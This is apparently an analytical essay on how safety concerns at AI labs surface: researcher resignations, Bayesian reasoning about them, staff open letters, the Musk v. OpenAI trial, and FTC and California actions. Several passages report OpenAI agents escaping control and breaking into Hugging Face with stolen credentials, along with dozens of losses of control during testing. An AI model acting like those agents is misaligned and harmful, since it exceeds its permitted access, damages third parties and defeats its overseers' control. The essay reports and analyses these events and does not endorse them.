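The resignation led much more directly to Coxon's appearance before the New York City Council on October 5. Council speaker Julie Menin had urged AI whistleblowers to testify, and Coxon came at her request, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, also confirmed plans to attend. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them.

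Coxon told the Council that AI companies "move fast, break things, fix them later", which might work for a photo-sharing app but not for AI. He thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and said this could end in extinction. This was his own forecast, whereas in September he had mainly reported his colleagues' fears. Izaguirre (2026) reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture, but the report contains no new incident or document from Coxon.

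The hearing did get company representatives to answer in public. Menin asked them to put a number on the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 percent because none of these was remotely acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". But Dwyer also said OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could keep them under control, a demanding standard that critics can now quote to the company.

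### David Robinson's essay on OpenAI

David Robinson explained his resignation from OpenAI in an Atlantic essay on October 3, less than a month after Coxon's posts. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the safety team's work on transparency. He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

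Robinson argued that AI companies were not nearly careful enough, and that OpenAI rushed from launch to launch with too little time for care. OpenAI follows an approach it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow in scale as the systems become more capable. His example was the attack on Hugging Face. He asked readers to imagine similar agents behaving like ransomware gangs and locking up hospitals.

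Robinson's criticism is more useful than a general warning of extinction. Trial and error works well when a company can find a mistake early and repair the damage, but badly when a single failure could be disastrous. It has probably taught OpenAI a good deal about ordinary misuse. People who disagree with Robinson about where today's models fall between these cases can use real incidents to argue their view.

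Robinson wanted AI developers to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where several layers of protection keep one person's error from causing a disaster. Constantin (2026) highlighted this comparison in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Robinson thought new rules and laws would not be enough without a change of culture.

OpenAI answered that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. In the weeks before the essay, it had cancelled its latest model over safety problems found in testing, stopped training its most advanced models and notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). The essay can't have caused these earlier decisions, although Robinson may have argued for some of them while he worked there. The decisions count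 partly against his criticism, because a company that cares only about its next launch would not cancel it. They also fit his description of a company that improves after something has gone wrong.

The essay came out shortly after the first report that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. TechCrunch reported no connection between the events, and Robinson presumably wrote most of the essay before that report.

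Robinson gave up more influence than Coxon did, since his successor will decide how candidly the next safety report describes a model's faults. J. Nathan Matias (2026), who knows Robinson and called him principled and pragmatic, argued that if someone like that concludes he can't fix a problem from the inside, others should notice and act. The argument depends on an acquaintance's view of Robinson's character, but Robinson's long service supports it, because outsiders can learn more from the resignation of someone who tried for years than from that of someone who left at the first disappointment.

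Other readers were less impressed. 爱范儿 quotes one who wanted anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and how much they have cashed out. Another joked that people find their moral compass once their descendants no longer need to work. Disclosure would help readers judge how large a financial sacrifice the resignation was. But wealth can also explain why people speak only when they leave, since it is easier to be honest without needing the next pay cheque.

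### How much should a resignation change an outsider's mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is one way to think about this. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain lab is seriously careless about safety. Suppose too that a researcher resigns publicly over safety, within a given year, at 50 percent of seriously careless labs and 20 percent of other labs. A public resignation is then 2.5 times as likely if the lab is careless. The odds of carelessness start at 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 2.5 gives 2.5 to 9, and the probability is

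2.5 / (2.5 + 9) ≈ 22%.

The outsider should now be about twice as worried, but should still think the lab is probably not seriously careless. Careful labs are much more common in the example, so they produce more public resignations in total, even at a lower rate.

A second resignation is as strong a sign of carelessness as the first only if the two are unconnected. If the second person would have left anyway, the odds that the lab is careless rise by another factor of 2.5, and the probability reaches 41 percent. But the second person may be a friend of the first, or may have decided to leave after reading the first person's posts. Suppose that after one researcher resigns, a second follows at 80 percent of careless labs and 60 percent of others. The second resignation is then only about 1.3 times as likely at a careless lab. The table applies these figures to 1,000 imaginary labs.

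| Invented example | Seriously careless labs | Other labs | Chance that a lab in this row is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labs | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Labs with one public resignation | 50 | 180 | 22% |
| Labs with a second, unconnected resignation | 25 | 36 | 41% |
| Labs with a second resignation prompted by the first | 40 | 108 | 27% |

If the second researcher would have followed the first out of any lab, careless or not, the probability stays at 22 percent.

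Coxon and Robinson left different companies, but their resignations are not fully independent evidence about the industry. Both men had worked at OpenAI, both left after the Hugging Face attack, and Robinson wrote his essay after Coxon's warning had shown that such a statement could draw a large audience. Robinson's essay still deserves more weight than a repetition of Coxon's warning would, because it adds observations from a different job.

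#### Staff turnover

The factor of 2.5 is the weakest part of the calculation. In a large company, somebody is likely to publicly resign in protest even if the company is careful. Suppose each employee has a 0.1 percent chance of doing so in a year at a careful lab and a 0.25 percent chance at a careless one. With 200 employees, the chance of at least one such resignation is about 18 percent at the careful lab and 39 percent at the careless one, so a resignation is fairly informative. With 3,000 employees, the chances are about 95 percent and almost 100 percent. Learning that somebody has resigned in protest would then raise the outsider's estimate of the chance that the lab is careless only from 10 percent to about 10.5 percent.

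A large lab is therefore better judged by how many people have left in protest, what share of the safety staff they were, and how much of its work they could see. The 3,000-person lab in the example would have about three protest resignations a year on average if it were careful and seven or eight if it were careless. Journalists report the resignations but rarely say how many safety researchers stayed.

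#### Personal motives

People also leave because they are exhausted, have quarrelled with a manager or want to start a company, and a principled explanation makes their departure look better. If such motives made a public resignation 20 percentage points more likely at every lab in the first example, the rates would be 70 and 40 percent, and the probability of carelessness would rise only to 16 percent. Evidence that someone gave up a lot, as Coxon did, makes a selfish motive less likely and so raises the probability of carelessness again.

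Motives matter less when someone who resigns makes a claim that others can check. Leike went on to work for a rival, but OpenAI's records would show how much computing power his team received. Readers have to rely far more on a person's character when that person reports only a feeling.

#### The silence of those who stay

If a public resignation is evidence that a company is careless, a year without one is evidence that it isn't. In the first example, such a year would lower the outsider's estimate from 10 percent to about 6.5 percent. A company's defenders can reasonably point out that thousands of employees have seen what the critic saw and stayed.

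Employees may stay quiet because they have unvested shares, fear dismissal, or believe they can do more good inside the lab. Some know nothing about the disputed decision. Silence from 3,000 employees is therefore much weaker evidence that all is well than 3,000 separate statements to that effect would be.

The replies from Hubinger and Marks also show that some safety researchers who stayed at Anthropic largely agreed with Coxon about the danger, and disagreed mainly about whether it was a reason to leave. Without those replies, an outsider might have supposed that the researchers who stayed thought he was exaggerating.

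## Joint letters and public statements by current staff

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks lead safety teams at Anthropic, so they could probably agree with Jacob Coxon in public without much risk. A junior researcher who posts the same opinion alone may annoy a manager and can't be sure any colleague will support them. Many people in that position will still sign a letter if enough others do.

A company can fire one critic without much trouble, but firing three hundred would disrupt its work. Outsiders also find it harder to attribute criticism to a personal grudge when many employees sign it. When worried employees all keep quiet, each may assume the others are content, which social psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. A signed letter can correct this by showing them that colleagues share their concern.

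### How one signature leads to the next

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how such groups form, or fail to form, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. His main example was a riot, but he thought the model also applied to strikes, voting and the spread of rumours.

Suppose ten employees are considering signing a letter against rushed safety tests. Each has a threshold, which is the number of colleagues who must sign before they will, and the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The employee with threshold 0 signs first, then the employee with threshold 1, and so on until all ten have signed and the team looks unanimous to an outsider.

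If the employee with threshold 1 becomes slightly more cautious and wants to see two names first, the letter ends up with a single signature. The employee with threshold 0 still signs, but one name isn't enough for anyone else. To an outsider, it looks as if one eccentric employee objects and the other nine are content. Yet nine of the ten feel exactly as they did before, and the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. If the employee with threshold 5 had moved to 6 instead, the letter would have stopped at five names.

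The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many people agree with a letter. In the version that stopped at one name, all ten employees would have signed if they had known that the other nine would, because nobody's threshold is above 9. An organiser can use this by collecting promises privately and publishing the letter only once it has enough names, so that nobody has to sign publicly when few others have. Organisers can also let people sign anonymously, which lowers the risk to the signer but reassures the next person less.

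Employees deciding whether to sign a letter consider who has signed as well as how many. Granovetter considered a version of his threshold model in which friends count for more than strangers, and at a company the name of a respected manager may influence colleagues as much as the names of twenty newcomers. The clearest example of a cascade at an AI developer is the OpenAI staff letter of November 2023, which almost everyone signed within days, though they were defending their chief executive.

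### Google staff against Project Maven

In 2018 Google employees ran an early campaign against their company's work on AI. Google had a contract to help with Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Employees who found out wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They demanded that he cancel the project, and that Google adopt, publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

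The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times reported on it in April 2018, and the number later passed 4,000. Google's parent company then employed about 85,000 people, so fewer than one in twenty had signed. Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories objected that the military could easily use it for these purposes once Google had delivered it.

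About a dozen employees resigned, according to Gizmodo. In June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, and a few days later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out weapons but allowed other work for the military. These decisions met most of the employees' first demand and part of their second. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

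A small minority may have been enough because they objected to one contract that Google could drop at little cost. Greene reportedly valued it at $9 million, although The Intercept published emails in which Google staff expected it to grow much larger. Losing engineers whom rivals wanted to hire could easily have cost more. Employees who want an AI developer to delay its main product are asking the company to give up far more money.

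### A Right to Warn

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for the freedom to accuse their companies of particular acts, but made no such accusations in the letter. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the abilities and weaknesses of their systems that the public does not, and have only weak duties to share it with governments. Staff could disclose this information, they wrote, but confidentiality agreements stopped them. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

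The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles. A company would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with money a person had already earned. It would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. It would let current and former staff raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

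The fourth principle was the most demanding for companies. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid revealing secrets unnecessarily and should try an adequate anonymous process, if one existed, before going public. But someone has to decide whether that process has failed, and neither the company nor a researcher whose complaint it has just rejected is an ideal judge. The independent organisation in the second principle might have been able to decide, so the fourth principle is hard to adopt without one.

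Only five of the letter's thirteen signatories were current employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed by name, while the other four, all from OpenAI, signed anonymously, as did two former OpenAI employees. The current employees' anonymity supports the letter's claim that staff feared retaliation, but it also makes their signatures less useful, because readers can't tell whether these signatories had run safety tests or only heard about them. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, endorsed the letter, which gave it some of the authority that the anonymous signatures could not.

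Some coverage made the letter sound more like an exposé than it was. Time's headline was *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers* (Burga, 2024), but the signatories had written that companies held important information and could not all be relied on to share it voluntarily.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record on safety and pointed to its existing internal channels. Google declined to comment to The New York Times. Neither company committed to the four principles in its response. OpenAI's 2026 policy on raising concerns comes closer to them, but reports still go to the company's own Compliance team rather than an independent organisation.

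### Pacing the Frontier

About a hundred times as many people signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of several AI companies. It appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

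Automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems. The signatories saw a real risk that this would improve the systems faster than people could learn to understand or control them. Society might then need more time, but each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

The employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, described their request as preparation for future coordination, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the letter called for neither a stop nor a pause. ABC7 Los Angeles, however, titled its report *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

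Fortune (2026) suggested that the signatories had chosen careful and slightly vague language because of the regulatory climate. Export controls had recently forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and government officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models. Employees may have been wary of inviting more government intervention. Vague wording also makes it easier to collect signatures.

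The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By early August, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison was citing 1,324. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed (Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Balesni) wrote in their October letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that 394 of the signatories were OpenAI employees. They credited Wang with coining the term "pacing".

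Many of the signatories were very senior. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did at least four of his co-founders. Other signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Sam Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

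In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. If AI companies are in this position, they need an outside authority to enforce a slowdown. But the executives talked as if they had thresholds like Granovetter's and would slow down if enough rivals did. In that case, it might be enough for each company to be able to check what the others are doing. The tools the signatories wanted could help either way, since an outside authority would also have to check whether companies were keeping to a limit.

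### When the chief executive signs too

After Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*, Anthropic employees had little to fear from signing it too, and some may have felt that they should. Its hundreds of signatures are therefore weaker evidence of courage than the four anonymous OpenAI signatures on the 2024 letter. They are still decent evidence of belief, because most people don't sign a warning about their own work if they think the warning is nonsense.

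An Anthropic employee who signed the same text as the chief executive was not clearly dissenting from anything the company was doing. Someone who wanted Anthropic to stop training larger models that week could sign, and so could someone who wanted it to continue at full speed until governments reached an agreement. Some of these differences are visible in the personal comments that 76 signatories added. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said people must coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

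Schulman also said he signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it too. This may be a letter's most valuable effect when its signatories don't all want the same policy. An OpenAI researcher who is privately worried now knows that the chief scientist is worried too, and that hundreds of colleagues know this.

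Sceptics could reply that the executives had endorsed a request that required nothing of them and passed the responsibility to Washington. This objection has some merit, since a chief executive can delay a model without a petition. But a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival, and an executive who believes this has reason to ask for rules that bind everyone.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in September in an essay that the company published on its website days after releasing GPT-6 Astra. He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Because the chief scientist wrote it and OpenAI published it, the statement was closer to an official position, though reporters would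 probably have treated the same sentence as a revolt if a junior employee had leaked it.

### The warning in California's complaint

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, in a passage on the need for stronger controls, that "current and former employees of OpenAI" had noted a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

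These words match a statement by one person, although they look like a quotation from a staff letter. Paul Christiano wrote the same 24 words in the same order on September 9 in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He had left OpenAI in 2021 and was becoming a director of its Foundation, which would not normally make him a current employee. Current staff may have repeated his sentence, but the complaint doesn't name any who did. As written, the plural makes one new director's opinion look like a group's.

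Christiano was also writing about the whole industry. He did not think AI companies in general, including OpenAI, were on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he said that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. In a footnote, he put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. This context slightly supports an objection by OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri. He said the state had singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

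California could have quoted current employees, since 394 of them had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But *Pacing the Frontier* mentions only a "real risk" that AI will advance beyond people's ability to control it, and doesn't call the loss of control catastrophic, irreversible or near. The sentence the state quoted from Christiano is more alarming than any it could have quoted from the staff. The misattribution, if it is one, probably matters little to the lawsuit, which is mainly about what OpenAI did before and after the attack, but it matters more to anyone who wants to know what OpenAI's employees think.

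### What the directors heard

A signature on a public letter does not show whether the signatory took a specific worry to the board and had it rejected, or never raised it with anyone. This matters for working out what went wrong, because in the first case the directors rejected a warning and in the second it never reached them. The letter's organisers can hardly include such details, which are usually confidential and unknown to most signatories.

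Employees' messages to one another are less polished than public statements and often more revealing, but outsiders seldom see them unless they leak. Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026), for example, is based on a set of internal Slack messages.

Unnamed sources can also be more specific than a letter. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' unreleased models had become too powerful to release safely. The report relied on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, according to *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (Marcus, 2026). Their claim is more useful than a general warning about the pace of AI because it concerns actual models and a decision that executives still have to make. But "many" could mean forty people or a thousand, and the sources could all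 come from the most worried teams at two large companies.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, responded that companies should never release a model without an internal consensus that it is safe. Taken literally, this would give every employee a veto, and managers might then show the test results to fewer people. A secret ballot of the staff who had seen the results would be more practical. Nobody would have to wait for a colleague to go first, and the directors would learn how many people had objected and out of how many.

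## What lawsuits and official investigations bring out

A lawsuit can force the release of employees' and directors' private messages and compel sworn testimony from people who had refused to talk to reporters. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI produced both kinds of evidence about Sam Altman's dismissal. Musk, a co-founder who now owns a rival company, sued over OpenAI's turn towards profit, but his lawyers spent a good deal of the trial on the dismissal.

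### How private records become public

A US lawsuit starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff makes unproven allegations about what the defendant did and which laws it broke. In the next stage, discovery, each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Lawyers question witnesses in depositions, which usually take place in an office with a court reporter present but no judge.

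The claims in a complaint largely determine which records the other side has to produce. Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. Eslinger reported in *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (2025) that a magistrate judge ordered the company in July 2025 to hand over documents on Altman's dismissal. The judge found them relevant to the claims of fraud and breach of charitable trust, whereas they would probably not have been relevant to a patent suit.

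Much of what lawyers collect never reaches the public. Outsiders usually see a record only when one side attaches it to a court filing or shows it to a jury, and even then the parties can ask the judge to seal it. Before the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused most of one group of sealing requests but let Musk black out one sentence.

The same ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), limited what the jury could hear, so the jurors decided the case without some evidence that was already public. Courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that one side offers as proof of what it asserts. The judge therefore excluded a Wall Street Journal article about the dismissal. She also excluded a former executive's posts of May 17, 2024, about leaving OpenAI, which were almost certainly Jan Leike's. Lawyers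 could question Helen Toner about the article she and Tasha McCauley had published in The Economist, because the two women had written it. OpenAI's witnesses could say that the company had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, but not that a prominent firm had investigated it independently.

### Ilya Sutskever's memos

Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, gave a deposition on October 1, 2025. Chelsea_Sun's *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* (2025) summarised public excerpts from it on November 2.

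According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, the independent directors asked Sutskever for screenshots to support what he was telling them about Altman. He sent them a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of turning executives against one another. Sutskever thought the directors should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo in a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". A second memo criticised Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

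Sutskever, one of the four people who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, had considered removing him for at least a year, but had waited until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly" with him. The dismissal looked sudden at the time, and Sutskever agreed that the process "was rushed", which he blamed on the directors' inexperience. His long wait doesn't make his accusations false, because someone who believes that the chief executive lies has good reason to wait until a complaint can succeed.

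The memo's weakness is that so much of it was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever also wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never checked it with Lightcap. He also didn't speak to several other people he named, because it "didn't occur" to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but no facts that had changed his view.

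The allegation most directly about safety is that Altman misled Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review by the company's safety board. Murati is effectively the only source for it. She has given sworn evidence and can say at first hand what Altman told her, and the screenshots may support her. Sutskever's memo also had a section on the allegation, but he took his account from Murati. He did not speak to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. Musk's governance expert, David Schizer, told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct, but Piedmont Exedra noted that he was assuming Musk's lawyers would prove it had happened.

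Sutskever's evidence also complicates Toner's account of the autumn of 2023. Toner has said that Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board after she published a paper that seemed to favour Anthropic. Sutskever thought the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to write, and he supported removing her at least at one point. Within weeks, he and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman.

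Sutskever also described talks that weekend about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over the combined company. The Information had reported an approach to Anthropic in November 2023, and Sutskever, who was on the call, confirmed that Dario and Daniela Amodei had taken part. He recalled that Toner was the most supportive director and that he himself was very unhappy about the idea. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. He did not know which side had approached the other first.

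### Mira Murati's evidence

The jury watched Murati's recorded testimony on May 6, 2026. She complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). When a lawyer asked whether, by the autumn of 2023, she thought Altman was honest, she paused for a long time and answered, "Not always."

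The court also released a memo that Murati had written to Altman in September 2022, more than a year before his dismissal. She told him that "constant panic" about projects and people was creating chaos, and that OpenAI talked about focus but tried to do everything fast. The Standard, which carried a Reuters report on the trial, gives the memo's title as "Feedback from Mira to Sam (only Sam had access to this)". She had evidently raised her concerns with Altman alone first. In a section of his own memo, Sutskever alleged "subtle retaliation" against her for her feedback.

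The 2022 memo is good evidence because Murati wrote it before anyone was fighting over Altman's job. But it describes a frantic way of running a company, and many successful founders could be described the same way. The more serious charge, dishonesty, is based on what she said later.

Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify his dismissal more fully. But Sutskever said in court that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to a Reuters report carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE. She may have listened without agreeing, or changed her mind when she saw that the company might collapse. Either way, her testimony supports the directors' complaint about Altman much more than it supports their decision to dismiss him.

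### What the directors, Altman and Nadella said under oath

Toner and McCauley testified by video and largely repeated what they had said in public in 2024. Toner again described "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, and said a starting point was Sutskever confiding his concerns. McCauley said the directors had heard that other people at OpenAI were copying Altman's dishonesty. She also said that after the dismissal they heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees about "an evil coup".

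Another former director, Shivon Zilis, supported Toner's claim about ChatGPT. She testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that it was released without any communication with them. Zilis has four children with Musk and works for one of his companies, so her support carries less weight than that of someone with no ties to the dispute.

Rosie Campbell, a less senior employee who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for artificial general intelligence, also testified at the trial. She said she had worried that the directors appointed after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. She left at the end of 2024, after learning that OpenAI would dissolve her team.

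Altman took the stand on May 12. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When Molo said that business associates had called him a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that. He attributed the conflict with the directors to misunderstandings and said "I was not trying to deceive the board", as Wang reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He also said he was not aware of some of the specific accusations, which is at least possible, since Sutskever had deliberately kept the memo from him.

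Other witnesses defended Altman. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, said Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings. Bret Taylor, who became chair after Altman's return, said Altman had been forthright about his outside investments. Molo cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who had accused Altman of lying or misleading people. That number probably overstates the independent evidence, because Sutskever got much of his evidence from Murati, and the directors got part of theirs from Sutskever.

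Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. He said Microsoft had tried to stabilise OpenAI, asking the board for clarity while preparing to hire Altman and his colleagues if necessary. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, said outside court that Nadella had been instrumental in bringing Altman back and choosing the new board. Nadella may not have needed to demand anything, because Microsoft's job offers had already left the directors with little bargaining power.

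The table compares the main facts now on record with the date when each became public.

| Fact or accusation | Date disclosed | Route |
|---|---|---|
| The directors thought Altman "not consistently candid" | November 17, 2023 | Board announcement |
| WilmerHale found a loss of trust between Altman and the board | March 2024 | OpenAI's summary of the review |
| The directors had no warning of ChatGPT's release | May 2024 | Toner's podcast interview; Zilis gave similar evidence at trial |
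| Sutskever's memo alleged "a consistent pattern of lying" | By November 2, 2025 | Deposition |
| Sutskever had considered the removal for at least a year | By November 2, 2025 | Deposition |
| Murati had complained to Altman of panic and chaos in 2022 | May 2026 | Document released at trial |
| Murati thought Altman "not always" honest | May 2026 | Recorded testimony shown at trial |

Only the first row was public during the week of the dismissal. The later evidence makes it very hard to believe that the directors invented their complaint afterwards, because senior executives had been putting similar complaints in writing. It also further weakens the theories about a secret breakthrough. But the court did not rule on each of Altman's alleged lies individually.

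### The verdict of May 18, 2026

The nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had missed the legal deadline for filing his claims. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Musk said he planned to appeal.

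The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The jury was never asked whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman, and the court did not decide whether he had misled his board.

During the trial, OpenAI's lead lawyer told reporters that Musk's side was engaging in "character assassination". As a competitor, Musk did have an interest in embarrassing Altman, but he could not dictate what Murati or Sutskever said. Sutskever also had a financial reason to go easy on OpenAI, since he estimated in court that his remaining stake in the company was worth about $7 billion. OpenAI won the case, but its former executives' sworn testimony remains on the record.

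### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

Government agencies can demand records before they sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026. On October 14 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Each was a request of more than 50 pages for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, as Curi reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026).

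The agency may investigate practices that are unfair to consumers or deceive them. A conflict between what a company told customers and what its own staff were saying is therefore more likely to matter than whether the model is too dangerous, which is not itself the legal test. A researcher's email objecting to a launch could become important evidence if the company was advertising the model's safety that week.

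OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the FTC, according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026). Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. It had also warned them that it would probably continue to attract more government scrutiny than other companies.

On October 26, while Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) describes the demand as apparent confirmation of a warning Anthropic had given. An FTC spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them. The agency has announced no findings against Anthropic. It generally keeps the material it collects confidential unless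 it goes to court, so an inquiry can uncover internal dissent without the public learning about it.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

On August 3, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve all materials related to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month. By then, OpenAI had said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

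California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company broke the state's law against unfair business practices and created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community at large. The state wants a court to order changes at the company, impose penalties and make it give up profits from the practices in question.

The two sides agree on much of what happened. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used stolen credentials and exploited a previously unknown flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers. It says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. California adds that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

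They disagree about whether OpenAI should have anticipated the attack. In the complaint, the California Attorney General calls it "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information. No court has ruled on these claims.

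According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. How alarming that number is depends on what counts as a loss of control. An agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that broke into a hospital database could each count as one incident.

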